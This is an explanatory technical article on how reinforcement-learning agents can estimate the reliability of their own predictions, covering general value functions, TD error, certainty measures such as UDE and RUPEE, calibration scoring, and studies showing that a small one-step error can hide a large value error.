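# How a learning agent can judge the reliability of its own predictions, and what this offers for transparency

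## What a learning agent predicts, and what it means to judge a prediction

A learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from what follows. Much of what it learns takes the form of predictions, such as how much current its motors will draw or how soon it will bump into a wall. Some of these predictions are poor, and an agent that relies on all of them equally will eventually act on a poor one. *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the agent also learn to predict internal signals from its own learning process, so that it can tell good predictions from poor ones. These signals include its prediction errors, the changes in its learned weights, and how often it has met a given situation. Earlier agents of this kind had predicted only external quantities, such as battery level or the position of a joint.

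The proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward how to behave. It is appealing because an agent can test a prediction about the world without human help, by carrying out the behaviour in question and comparing the outcome with what it expected. Sherstan and colleagues wanted the agent to judge reliability in the same way, learning step by step during operation, with computation that grows only in proportion to the size of its input. They allowed that other methods, such as statistical confidence intervals, might also work. Theirs is a short position paper with one toy illustration. Sherstan's 2020 doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, *Representation and General Value Functions*, treats the subject more fully.

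### Returns, general value functions and the TD error

Take a small wheeled robot that drives forward and measures its motor current at every time step. To predict "how much current from here on", it needs a single number that sums up the future readings. Reinforcement learning uses the return, a sum in which later readings count for less:

Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + …

Here C is the reading and γ (gamma), the discount, is usually a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0, only the next reading counts. With γ = 0.9, the readings carry weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the prediction extends roughly ten steps ahead, by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ). A steady draw of 2 amps then gives a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

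In ordinary reinforcement learning, the signal in this sum is the reward, and the expected return from a given state is the value of that state. A general value function (GVF) uses the same sum but allows any signal the agent can sense or compute, called the cumulant. The cumulant, the discount, and the policy, meaning the way of behaving on which the prediction depends, together define what a GVF predicts. The discount may vary with the situation. Sherstan gives the example "If I drive forward, how long until my bump sensor is activated?" Here the cumulant is 1 at every step, and the discount stays high, such as 0.99, until the sensor fires, when it drops to 0. The sum is then the number of steps to the wall, slightly reduced by the discount, so a wall ten steps away gives about 9.6.

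An agent can hold many GVFs at once, and researchers have run thousands in parallel on a simple mobile robot. An agent can also use one prediction to learn another. For example, a robot that can predict whether it would touch something by reaching forward can use that prediction to learn what it would touch after turning left. An unreliable prediction makes the predictions that depend on it less reliable, which is one reason to measure the reliability of each.

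The agent cannot wait for the whole future to arrive before it learns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this by comparing each prediction with a slightly better-informed one made a step later. The gap between the two is the TD error:

δₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

where V(Sₜ) is the agent's estimate for its present state and V(Sₜ₊₁) its estimate for the next. Say the robot's present estimate is 20. It takes one step, reads a current of 3 amps, and arrives in a state for which its estimate is 22. With γ = 0.9 the better-informed figure is 3 + 0.9 × 22 = 22.8, so the TD error is 2.8. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new figure. If that fraction, the step size, is 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.28 to 20.28.

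The value error is the amount by which a prediction is wrong, meaning the gap between the prediction and the true expected return. The TD error can differ from it a good deal. Suppose the motor draws either 0 or 4 amps at random, with equal chance, at every step. The true expected return is 20. An agent whose estimates are all exactly 20 still gets a TD error of −2 or +2 each time. Now suppose the draw is a steady 2 amps, but the agent's estimates are 11 for this state and 10 for the next. The TD error is 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = 0, although the true expected return is still 20 and the value error is therefore 9.

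The agent also cannot compute the value error, because its data never contain the true expected return. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, describe the usual substitute, the empirical return error. The agent records the cumulants over a stretch of time, sums them with the proper discounts, and compares the sum with the prediction it made at the start of the stretch. The result covers only situations the agent has encountered.

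Judging by error can also favour the wrong predictor. In their example, a signal switches on and off, and two estimators predict its return with γ = 0.3. One rises and falls before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's previous value and has the lower error. For a robot that needs warning of a collision, the repeated value is useless because it changes only after the collision. Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, goes further and argues that an agent should choose its predictions by their use in decision-making and not by accuracy alone. Low error is therefore good evidence of how closely a prediction has matched the data so far, but much weaker evidence that anyone should act on it.

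### Certainty and confidence

Writers on this subject use "certainty" and "confidence" in many ways, often as synonyms. Sherstan's thesis uses a distinction from neuroscience. *Confidence and certainty* (Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs, 2016) proposes reserving "confidence" for the probability that a decision or proposition is correct given the evidence, and using "certainty" for the brain's encoding of all other probability distributions over sensory and cognitive variables.

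Sherstan defines certainty by the width of the distribution over a prediction's possible outputs, given some source of input, with a narrower distribution meaning higher certainty. Certainty can differ between sources, so a robot may be quite certain of an object's position by touch and much less certain by sight. Confidence is the agent's own estimate of the probability that its choice is right, given everything it knows, so it is subjective and can be wrong. For a reinforcement-learning agent, confidence is the estimated probability that the action it selects is the one an optimal policy would select.

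An agent's certainty about a prediction and its confidence in the action it chooses need not increase together. Suppose a delivery cart estimates that an obstacle is between two and nine metres ahead, and anything nearer than ten metres calls for braking. The cart is uncertain about the distance, but its confidence in braking should be high because every distance in that range leads to the same action. If the estimate is instead between nine and eleven metres, the cart is more certain about the distance but less confident in its choice, because only some of those distances call for braking.

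Many agents never represent a full distribution over outcomes, because this can be impractical. Sherstan therefore suggests using simpler quantities instead. A certainty measure is any quantity that the agent computes about its own learning or experience and that is relevant to how far to trust a prediction. Examples include an average of recent errors and a count of visits. Sherstan and colleagues called these "confidence measures" in 2016. The later name fits better, because a visit count is not the probability that a prediction is right and can at most help the agent estimate it.

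### Noise and ignorance

A distribution may be wide because the agent has seen too little data, because its model is wrong, or because the world is random at that point, and the width alone does not show which. To separate randomness from lack of knowledge, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no ordinary source of information would settle the toss in advance. Uncertainty about the toss is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the word is called ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty.

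A single probability does not show whether an agent is uncertain because the outcome is random or because it lacks data. An agent that knows a coin is fair predicts heads with probability one half, and so does an agent that knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias. The difference may not matter if both must bet immediately. It matters when an agent can postpone a decision, decline to answer or collect more data, because more data will help it predict the unknown coin but not the fair one.

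What looks like noise to an agent depends on what it can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees two, so the apparent noise came from a missing input. In a similar example from Sherstan, an agent turns left at a junction one day and right the next, and its position sensor reads −1 or 1 accordingly. A GVF whose only input is the agent's presence at the junction learns to predict the average, 0, a reading that never occurs. If the input also includes the previous day's choice, the GVF can predict each day's reading exactly.

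*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that a common textbook definition of ignorance, the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, contradicts the standard mathematical measure of it. That measure is the information that the unknown fact carries about the target. The proof uses an example with two regions. All the training data come from the first region, where every label is a coin flip. The question concerns the second region, where every label equals a hidden bit. By the standard measure, all the uncertainty about the second region's labels is ignorance. More data from the first region never reduces it, but a single example from the second region removes it.

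Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: noise, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere removes. An agent that chooses its own path often faces the third kind. For example, a robot that always takes the same corridor can learn that corridor well but learn nothing about the room at the end of it.

Researchers also disagree about what ignorance is. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, each entirely sure of a different answer. This learner is as ignorant as it could be if ignorance means disagreement between the remaining models, but it has almost no ignorance left if ignorance shrinks as models are ruled out. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a fuller representation of uncertainty, finds more agreement on how to define noise,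 with ignorance often treated as whatever remains. It also cites results in which scores built to capture noise were better at detecting inputs unlike the training data than scores built to capture ignorance, though one would expect the opposite. The distinction between noise and ignorance is still useful for asking whether more experience would change a given certainty measure, and what that experience would have to be of, but it is less well supported as an exact division of uncertainty into two parts.

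### Five conjectures

Sherstan sets out the case for self-assessment as five conjectures. They concern the agent's state representation, which is its internal description of the present situation and the basis on which it chooses actions. In plain words:

1. The description improves when it includes signals about the agent's own learning and experience.
2. It improves further when it includes predictions of those signals.
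3. Certainty measures help the agent to estimate how likely its choice is to be right.
4. Certainty measures let the agent work out when to use a prediction, and how.
5. Several certainty measures, and not just one, improve the agent's decisions and its learning.

The most distinctive of these claims is that such signals belong in the state representation. Many earlier systems computed something similar, but used it either to adjust the reward or to drive a hand-written rule. Sherstan objects that a reward bonus for entering a rarely visited place arrives only after the agent has gone there, so the agent learns to go back to places that used to be unfamiliar. If the state representation includes the visit estimate, the agent might instead learn to seek out unfamiliar places in general, even in a building it has never entered. It might equally learn the opposite habit, and slow down in a new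 room until its predictions have proved reliable there.

Several measures are useful because uncertainty has several causes. Large errors suggest noise or a missing input if the agent has visited the state a thousand times, but after only two visits they may only mean that it has not learned yet. The agent needs both the error and the visit count to tell these cases apart.

Adding these measures to the agent's state has a drawback under Sherstan's own criteria, which say that a good state representation contains everything the agent needs and nothing extra that might confuse it. Ten measures for each of a thousand predictions would add ten thousand inputs, many of them redundant. These inputs would also drift as the agent learned, even in an unchanging world. The thesis offers the five statements as motivation and demonstrates how some of the measures behave in simulation and on robot arms.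 Whether the gain outweighs the clutter in a large system is a separate empirical question.

### Two axes and ten candidates

Sherstan places every certainty measure on two axes. Recency is how far back the measure looks, from the present moment to the whole of the agent's experience. State is how far the measure depends on the situation the agent is in, from not at all to very finely. The squared TD error gives an example for each corner:

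| | The present moment | All past experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the state | Squared TD error at this step | Largest squared TD error so far |
| Depends on the state | Squared TD error the agent expects in this state | Largest squared TD error so far in this state |

A measure that ignores the state takes little computation and works as long as one moment resembles the next. When the agent enters unfamiliar states, however, the measure changes only after the predictions have started to fail. A measure that depends on the state can warn the agent beforehand. The agent can also evaluate it for states it is not currently in, which makes it useful for planning. But the agent needs enough experience of each region for the measure to be informative there. A designer can reduce this problem by starting the expected error high everywhere, so that predictions in an unvisited state are treated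 as doubtful until experience shows otherwise.

The thesis then goes through ten candidates:

| Candidate measure | What should make the agent cautious |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of past predictions | Large errors lately, or in this state |
| Recent variation in the prediction | An output that swings from moment to moment |
| Visits to the current state | Few visits |
| Time since the last visit | A long gap |
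| Predictability of the next state | Frequent surprises about what comes next |
| Convergence of the prediction | An estimate that is still moving as learning goes on |
| Age of the state information | Reliance on old observations |
| Distance into the future | Depends on what the agent is predicting |
| Variance of the target signal | Widely scattered outcomes |
| Plausibility of the predicted value | A value outside the signal's normal range |

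An agent's output can fluctuate for more than one reason. Its inputs may sit close to the boundary between two bins it sorts them into, so that a trivial change in input changes the prediction. A better representation would fix this. Or the agent may not have seen enough yet, which Sherstan compares to a cat on a lawn that crouches and stares at a possible threat until it can tell whether the threat is real. The age of information also matters, because an agent with a limited view must fill in the rest from memory. A general has reason to hesitate over week-old reports of enemy positions, even if the reports were good when they arrived.

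Predictions about the distant future can be more or less certain than predictions about the near future. Sherstan, then close to finishing the doctorate, could predict with high confidence still being a student the next day and no longer being one two years later, but six months ahead was hard to predict. The link between horizon and confidence is even weaker for GVFs, because a GVF predicts an average, and in a stable world under a fixed policy that average stays the same however long the horizon. A longer horizon mainly makes the average harder to learn, which a measure of convergence should already reflect.

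Some of these measures can themselves be GVFs. If one GVF predicts motor current, another can use the squared TD error of that prediction as its cumulant, with a discount of 0, to learn how large an error to expect in each state. The same learning rule then produces both the prediction and an assessment of it. Sherstan had not found a way to express other candidates on the list as GVFs.

### How to score a self-assessment

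A self-assessment is also a kind of prediction, and it can be wrong. The standard methods for scoring self-assessments apply to a system that gives right or wrong answers and attaches a confidence to each. Researchers now use these methods mostly to score language models' estimates of whether their own answers are right, but the arithmetic is the same for any agent.

Suppose two systems answer the same long list of questions, and each gets 70% of them right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one.

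| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| System A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| System B | 0.31 | 1 | 0.199 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, with each group weighted by its size. System A has a single group, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its error is 0. System B has two groups. The group with confidence 0.9 makes up 70% of the answers and is always right, so its gap is 0.1. The group with confidence 0.8 makes up the other 30% and is always wrong, so its gap is 0.8. System B's error is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

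The result depends on the grouping. If 80% and 90% fell into the same group, System B would have an average confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its error would drop to 0.17 without any change in its behaviour. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids fixed groups by using a smoothed version of the score.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that would win, with a tie counting as half a win. Every bet on System A's answers is a tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. System B scores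 1 because its right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

The Brier score takes account of both properties. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasts. In the form used here, it is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. System A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and System B scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.199. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a system does best on average by stating the true probability. The calibration error lacks this safeguard. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a system can push it towards zero just by quoting its overall accuracy every time, which is what System A does.

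The two systems have nearly equal Brier scores, although they fail in opposite ways. The score can be split into parts that show the difference, which *EpiCaR* (2026) gives as a reason for using it. It equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence levels sort right answers from wrong ones (the resolution), plus a term for the difficulty of the task (the uncertainty). Both systems get 70% of answers right, so the difficulty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. System A's other two terms are zero, so its score is 0.21. System B sorts its answers perfectly, so its resolution term cancels the full 0.21, but its misleading confidence levels give it a calibration term of 0.199, which is also its final score.

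Calibration and discrimination are different strengths that help different users. A user who receives a thousand answers from System A can correctly expect about 300 mistakes but can't tell which answers are wrong. If the answers come from System B, a user who relies on its stated confidence will expect about 130 mistakes when there are actually 300. But a user who has learned to recheck every answer with a stated confidence below 85% will catch all 300.

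System B's failing is also easier to fix than System A's. With a record of past outcomes, an engineer can relabel System B's 90% as "right" and its 80% as "wrong", and its confidence ratings become perfect for as long as its errors follow the same pattern. Relabelling can't help System A, because it gives every answer the same number. Stretching or squeezing a confidence scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change the AUROC. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the confidence numbers are accurate. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a case in which every confidence is below 1% and the AUROC is still a perfect 1.

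Most of Sherstan's ten candidates are not initially on a probability scale. For example, a visit count might be 12, and the robot's TD error of 2.8 gives a squared error of 7.84. A GVF also outputs a quantity, so a designer must first decide how close that quantity must be to the observed return to count as right. The designer can then test discrimination by checking whether low counts or large errors go with the predictions that miss. Testing calibration also requires using past outcomes to turn the count or error into a probability.

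## Recent prediction error as a sign of reliability

To decide how far to trust a prediction, an agent can start with how wrong its recent predictions have been. Sherstan calls past accuracy the most direct of the ten candidates and treats the other nine as substitutes or supplements. Tracking it takes little extra computation, because the agent already computes the TD error at every step of ordinary learning. But errors on different signals come in different units, and noise can produce large errors even when a prediction is good. A TD error also compares one of the agent's estimates with another, so it can be small when both are wrong in the same way.

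### An expected error for each state

The simplest measure is the second GVF introduced earlier, which uses a discount of 0 to predict the first one's next squared TD error. If U(s) is its estimate for state s, the agent updates it after every step by the rule

U(Sₜ) ← U(Sₜ) + α(δₜ² − U(Sₜ))

where α is the step size. Suppose the designer starts U at 100 everywhere and sets α to 0.1. The robot's TD error of 2.8 from the earlier example has a square of 7.84, so U drops from 100 to 90.8. If errors of that size keep coming, U reaches about 40 after ten visits to the state and about 8.3 after fifty. The caution that the high starting value creates thus wears off one state at a time.

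Squaring gives rare large errors a lot of weight. Nine errors of 1 and one error of 10 have an average size of 1.9 but an average square of 10.9. This weighting suits a robot for which one large error does more harm than many small ones. The measure also depends on the features, the numbers the predictor uses to represent the situation. If two situations have identical features, the agent learns a single blended error estimate for both, even if its predictions are excellent in one and useless in the other.

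U also mixes the average TD error, which more learning can often reduce, with the variance of the TD error, which may be pure noise. The average squared TD error in a state equals the square of the average TD error plus the variance. The average TD error, taken over everything that might happen next, is the Bellman error (some authors reverse its sign). For the earlier motor with a random draw, even a perfect predictor has TD errors of −2 or +2, so U settles at 4.

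To remove the noise, an agent could take two independent next steps from the same state and multiply the two TD errors. For the random motor, the products are +4 and −4 equally often, so they average to the correct answer of 0. This requires restarting from the same state, which a simulator can do but a robot in a corridor cannot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, because of this double-sampling problem, nobody can estimate the squared Bellman error from recorded data without further assumptions.

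### Unexpected demon error

A robot may hold thousands of predictions in amps, degrees and volts, and an error of 3 means something different for each. Unexpected demon error (UDE) puts them on a common scale by comparing the recent error with what is usual for that predictor. ("Demon" is an older name for a GVF together with its learning process.) Sherstan takes the measure from earlier work on robot exploration, which used it to direct a robot towards surprising states. The formula is

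UDE = | δ̄ / (σ + ε) |, with δ̄ ← (1 − β)δ̄ + βδ

Here δ̄ is a moving average of the TD error, σ is the standard deviation of the TD error since learning began, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older errors lose weight in the average. If δ̄ is 3, the UDE is 0.3 when σ is 10 and 6 when σ is 0.5.

The moving average keeps the sign of each error, so errors that fall equally on both sides of zero tend to cancel. The random motor that holds U at 4 therefore produces a low UDE if β is small. For independent errors with an average of zero, δ̄ has a standard deviation of σ√(β/(2 − β)). That is about 0.07σ when β is 0.01, so a UDE of 1 would be very rare. With β at 0.6, the value Sherstan used on a robot arm, it is about 0.65σ, and a UDE of 1 is fairly common. But the larger β responds to a change within a step or two, compared with around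 a hundred steps for the smaller one, so a designer who wants early warning has to accept more false alarms.

A low UDE shows only that the errors are normal for that predictor, and its normal errors may be large. A predictor that has always been erratic has a large σ, which keeps its UDE low. Early mistakes have a similar effect, because σ covers the whole history. Suppose the errors had a standard deviation of 10 for the first 1,000 steps and 1 for the next 9,000. σ is then about 3.3, so a recent average error of 3 gives a UDE of only 0.9, even though that error is three times the current standard deviation. UDE also doesn't depend on the state, so it rises only after the predictions have begun to fail. It detects change well, but an agent also needs a measure like U to judge whether its usual predictions are accurate.

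### RUPEE: how much is left to learn

A predictor may keep making errors because it is still learning or because its features cannot support a better prediction. The Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate (RUPEE) is meant to capture only the errors that further learning could remove. It works off-policy, meaning the agent can learn about one way of behaving while it behaves in another.

RUPEE estimates the square root of the mean squared projected Bellman error. "Projected" means that this measure counts only the part of the Bellman error that the features can express. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, so this is the only part it can correct by changing its weights. If the TD error tends to be positive when a certain feature is active, the agent can reduce the error by raising that feature's weight. If the errors show no such pattern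 with any feature, changing the weights won't help.

To compute it, the agent keeps a second set of weights, h, that learns to predict the TD error from the features φ. It also keeps a running average, m, of the TD error multiplied by e, a fading record of recently active features. Kearney and colleagues give the update, which in this notation is:

1. τ ← (1 − β₀)τ + β₀
2. β ← β₀ / τ
3. m ← (1 − β)m + βδe
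4. h ← h + α(δe − (h·φ)φ)
5. RUPEE = √|h·m|

The first two lines let m adjust quickly at the start. With τ starting at 0 and β₀ set to 0.1, β equals 1 on the first step, so m becomes equal to the first sample. On the second step β is about 0.53, so m is roughly the average of the two samples. After many steps β settles at 0.1, and older samples gradually lose weight.

For a predictor whose only feature always equals 1, if e holds only the current feature, h and m both approach the average TD error, so RUPEE approaches the size of that average. If errors of +2 and −2 occur equally often, RUPEE is near 0, because the one weight is already as good as it can be. RUPEE is near 3 if the errors average 3, and raising the weight would then improve the predictions.

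RUPEE's computation grows only linearly with the number of features, so a robot can run it for many predictions at once. A low value means that a prediction is close to the best its features allow, but Kearney and colleagues stress that the prediction may still be inaccurate. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, add that the running average is biased because it mixes errors from older weights with errors from the current ones. They also warn against using the measure to compare learning algorithms with different objectives, since some do not try to minimise the projected error.

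### Why a small one-step error can hide a large value error

U, UDE and RUPEE all start from the one-step error, but what an agent ultimately needs to know is the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that the first is a poor stand-in for the second. Their argument rests on a short piece of algebra. If each estimate is the true value plus a value error Δ, the true values cancel when the agent compares one estimate with the next, and what remains is

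Bellman error in s = Δ(s) − γ × (average Δ in the next state)

The TD error measures how much the value error changes from one state to the next, apart from a small correction for the discount, so a value error that is the same in every state almost disappears. Suppose the robot's motor draws a steady 2 amps, with γ = 0.9 and a true return of 20, and every estimate is 25. Each estimate is 5 too high, but the TD error is only 2 + 0.9 × 25 − 25 = −0.5. U then settles at 0.25, while the perfect predictor of the randomly varying motor has a U of 4, so an agent that trusts predictions with a low U would trust the wrong estimates over the perfect predictor's.

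Fujimoto and colleagues give a starker case with γ = 0.99. One set of estimates is too high by 1 in every state, and another is too high or too low by 1, at random, in each state. The two sets are equally accurate, but the average size of the Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. If the constant error in the first set grows from 1 to 100, the average Bellman errors become equal, although the first set's estimates are now off by 100 times as much as the second's.

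They also prove how wide the gap can be. If the Bellman error has an average size of B over the states that the policy visits, the value error has an average size between B/(1 + γ) and B/(1 − γ). For B = 1 this gives:

| Discount | Smallest possible value error | Largest possible value error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 100 |

The lower limit applies when the errors switch direction at every step, and the upper limit when they are all in the same direction. The objection therefore does not apply to predictions of the next reading, but it is strong for predictions a hundred steps ahead.

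When data are missing, an estimate can also fit every recorded step and still be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a world with two states in which every reward is 0, so every true value is 0 too. The agent has recorded only one step, from the first state to the second, and has never seen what follows. With γ = 0.99, it could estimate 99 for the first state and 100 for the second. These estimates fit the recorded step perfectly, since 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, but the first is wrong by 99. It could be wrong by any other amount and still fit, provided the second estimate changed to match. Conversely, if the agent estimated 0 for the first state and −100 for the second, the first estimate would be exactly right but have a one-step error of 99.

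More of the same data would not help because it would not include the missing experience, as in Young's third kind of uncertainty. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever the policy can reach something that the data lack. They conclude that any error metric based on a finite set of off-policy data must fail in some cases.

### What happened in training

Fujimoto and colleagues then checked whether these problems arise with ordinary algorithms. They used five simulated robots that walk, hop or run, each controlled by a fixed expert policy. The simulator and the policies are deterministic, so the TD error equals the Bellman error apart from its sign, and noise cannot explain the results. They closely approximated the true values by running each policy and adding up the discounted rewards.

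They compared three training methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both estimates in the TD error to bring them closer together. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the later estimate fixed for a while and moves only the earlier one towards it. Monte Carlo training does not use the one-step error and instead fits its estimates to the observed returns. With a million steps of on-policy data, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo, but residual minimisation usually had the highest value error.

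With off-policy data, the Bellman error and the value error were almost unrelated. The researchers added noise to the expert's behaviour while collecting data, then used each method to predict the returns of the noiseless expert. These are the results for Humanoid, one of the five robots, with the Bellman error given as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
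|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times larger than residual minimisation, but a value error about six times smaller. Residual minimisation can make a step fit by changing the later estimate, even when the data contain nothing to correct that estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the later estimate fixed during each update, so it depends more on how well the predictor generalises to situations outside the data.

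A smaller test removed the missing-data problem by training and testing on one complete run of 1,000 steps. Depending on the method, the ratio of value error to Bellman error still ranged from near its lower theoretical limit, about 0.5, to near its upper limit, about 100.

One of their results supports using the one-step error. Among predictors trained by the same method and tested on-policy, average Bellman error and average value error were strongly correlated. An agent that tracks one predictor's progress, on data from the behaviour being predicted, is in roughly this position, so a falling error is reasonable evidence of improvement. This evidence is much weaker when the agent compares predictors trained in different ways or asks about behaviour it seldom tries, and such off-policy questions are one of the main attractions of GVFs. The correlation also concerns averages over many states,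 so it does not show that U can identify which individual states have bad predictions.

### A predictor that only repeats what it last saw

The one-step shortcut is only part of the problem. When Kearney and colleagues scored the predictors against observed returns, the one that repeats a signal's previous value, which they call a tracking predictor, still had the lower error. They then tested what happens when other predictions depend on a tracking predictor.

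The agent was in a walled 30-by-30-block pen in the video game Minecraft. It received 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and a signal that showed whether it was touching a wall. It learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached forward. Two more GVFs used that prediction as their cumulant to predict whether the agent would touch something after turning left or right.

Kearney and colleagues built two versions of this network. In one, the forward-touch predictor had a rich set of features. In the other, it had a single feature that always equalled 1, so it could not distinguish one place from another. It could only raise its one weight while the agent was touching a wall and lower it afterwards. The left and right predictors had adequate features in both versions.

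Over 250,000 steps and 30 trials, the single-feature predictor accumulated less RUPEE than the predictor with rich features, so a designer who chose between them by RUPEE would have kept the wrong one. This may be because, as the arithmetic above shows, RUPEE with one feature is roughly the size of the recent average TD error, and a single weight that quickly follows the touch signal can keep that average small.

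The predictions built on the tracker were worse. In runs where the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the right-hand prediction rose before the turn, while the wall was still in front. The left-hand prediction indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it. Those built on the better forward-touch predictor matched the true layout more closely, yet the RUPEE of the left and right predictions differed only slightly between the two networks. The researchers could see the failure because they knew where the walls were, but an agent in a less orderly environment would not have that information.

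### Reading the step sizes and weights

Kearney and colleagues propose looking inside the learning process instead. In their method every feature has its own step size, and the agent adjusts it by a rule whose core is

ln αᵢ ← ln αᵢ + θδφᵢωᵢ

Here θ is a small constant and ωᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight of feature i. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, the product is positive and the step size grows, since one larger step could have replaced several small ones. If it pushes the other way, the weight has probably overshot and the step size shrinks. The full algorithm also limits each step to avoid overshooting on a single example. The step size for a useful, well-learned feature should end up small.

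Step sizes alone only partly solved the problem. The average step size for the tracker-based left and right predictions stayed at about 0.25 throughout, a sign that learning never settled, while the step sizes for the better versions shrank as expected. But the two forward-touch predictors had similar step sizes late in learning, because the tracker's single weight had also settled.

The researchers then divided the size of each weight by its step size, |w|/α, and averaged the results. A feature scores highly if its weight is large and has stopped changing much. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a step size of 0.01 scores 80. A weight of 0.1 with the same step size scores 10, and a weight of 0.8 with a step size of 0.25 scores 3.2. This score separated the good predictors from the bad ones in both layers. The tracker's weight was small, so its score stayed low even after its step size had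 fallen.

The result is promising, but it comes from one environment and an extreme contrast between a rich set of features and a single constant. Most bad predictors will be less obviously bad. The score also depends on units. A designer who records current in milliamps instead of amps multiplies every weight by 1,000 and can raise the score by the same factor. The score is therefore safest for comparing predictors of the same signal. Even then, a high score shows that the predictor relies on stable features, which is some evidence, but not proof, that it anticipates events.

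### Estimating the value error itself

The algebra that causes this problem also suggests a solution. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the value error in a state equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors from that state onwards. For the robot whose estimates were all 5 too high, the Bellman error is 0.5 at every step, so the discounted sum is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent could therefore train a second GVF on the signed TD error, using the first GVF's discount instead of 0, to estimate the correction its prediction needs.

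However, the second GVF may learn nothing useful if it uses the same linear features and TD method as the first. Once the first has finished learning, its remaining errors have no pattern that those features can capture, so the second learns a correction of zero everywhere. The second GVF needs richer features, different data or another training method to correct those errors.

An agent cannot determine some errors from its observations alone. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates a proof from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning that, in general, features and rewards do not determine the value error or the Bellman error. In one version of the random motor, a coin toss sets each reading to 0 or 4 amps. In another, a hidden switch sets the reading, and the switch moves at random before every step. A predictor that always answers 2 amps gives the exact expected reading in the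 first version. In the second it is wrong by 2 amps every time, because the expected reading depends on the switch. The agent records the same kind of data in both versions.

*Commit to the Bit* shows that an agent can learn a related quantity, the value risk, from such data, and that the same predictor minimises both the value risk and the value error. The agent can therefore identify which of its predictors is best, even when it cannot tell how large that predictor's value error is.

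An experimenter can estimate the error better with a simulator, by restarting it from a chosen state as often as necessary. Sajed and colleagues asked how many such runs, or rollouts, it takes to estimate the value error with a guarantee. Earlier studies had chosen the number by intuition, and their choices ranged from 10 rollouts per state on a physical system to 5,000 rollouts from each of 5,000 states. Sajed and colleagues average the returns from many rollouts to closely estimate each sampled state's true value, store these estimates, and compare any predictor with them.

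They recommend a percentage error with a ceiling. If the true values of two states are −1,000 and −1, predictions of −990 and −11 both miss by 10, although the first is far better. Their score divides the error by the size of the true value plus a small constant. With that constant set to 1 and a ceiling of 200%, the two predictions score about 1% and 200%.

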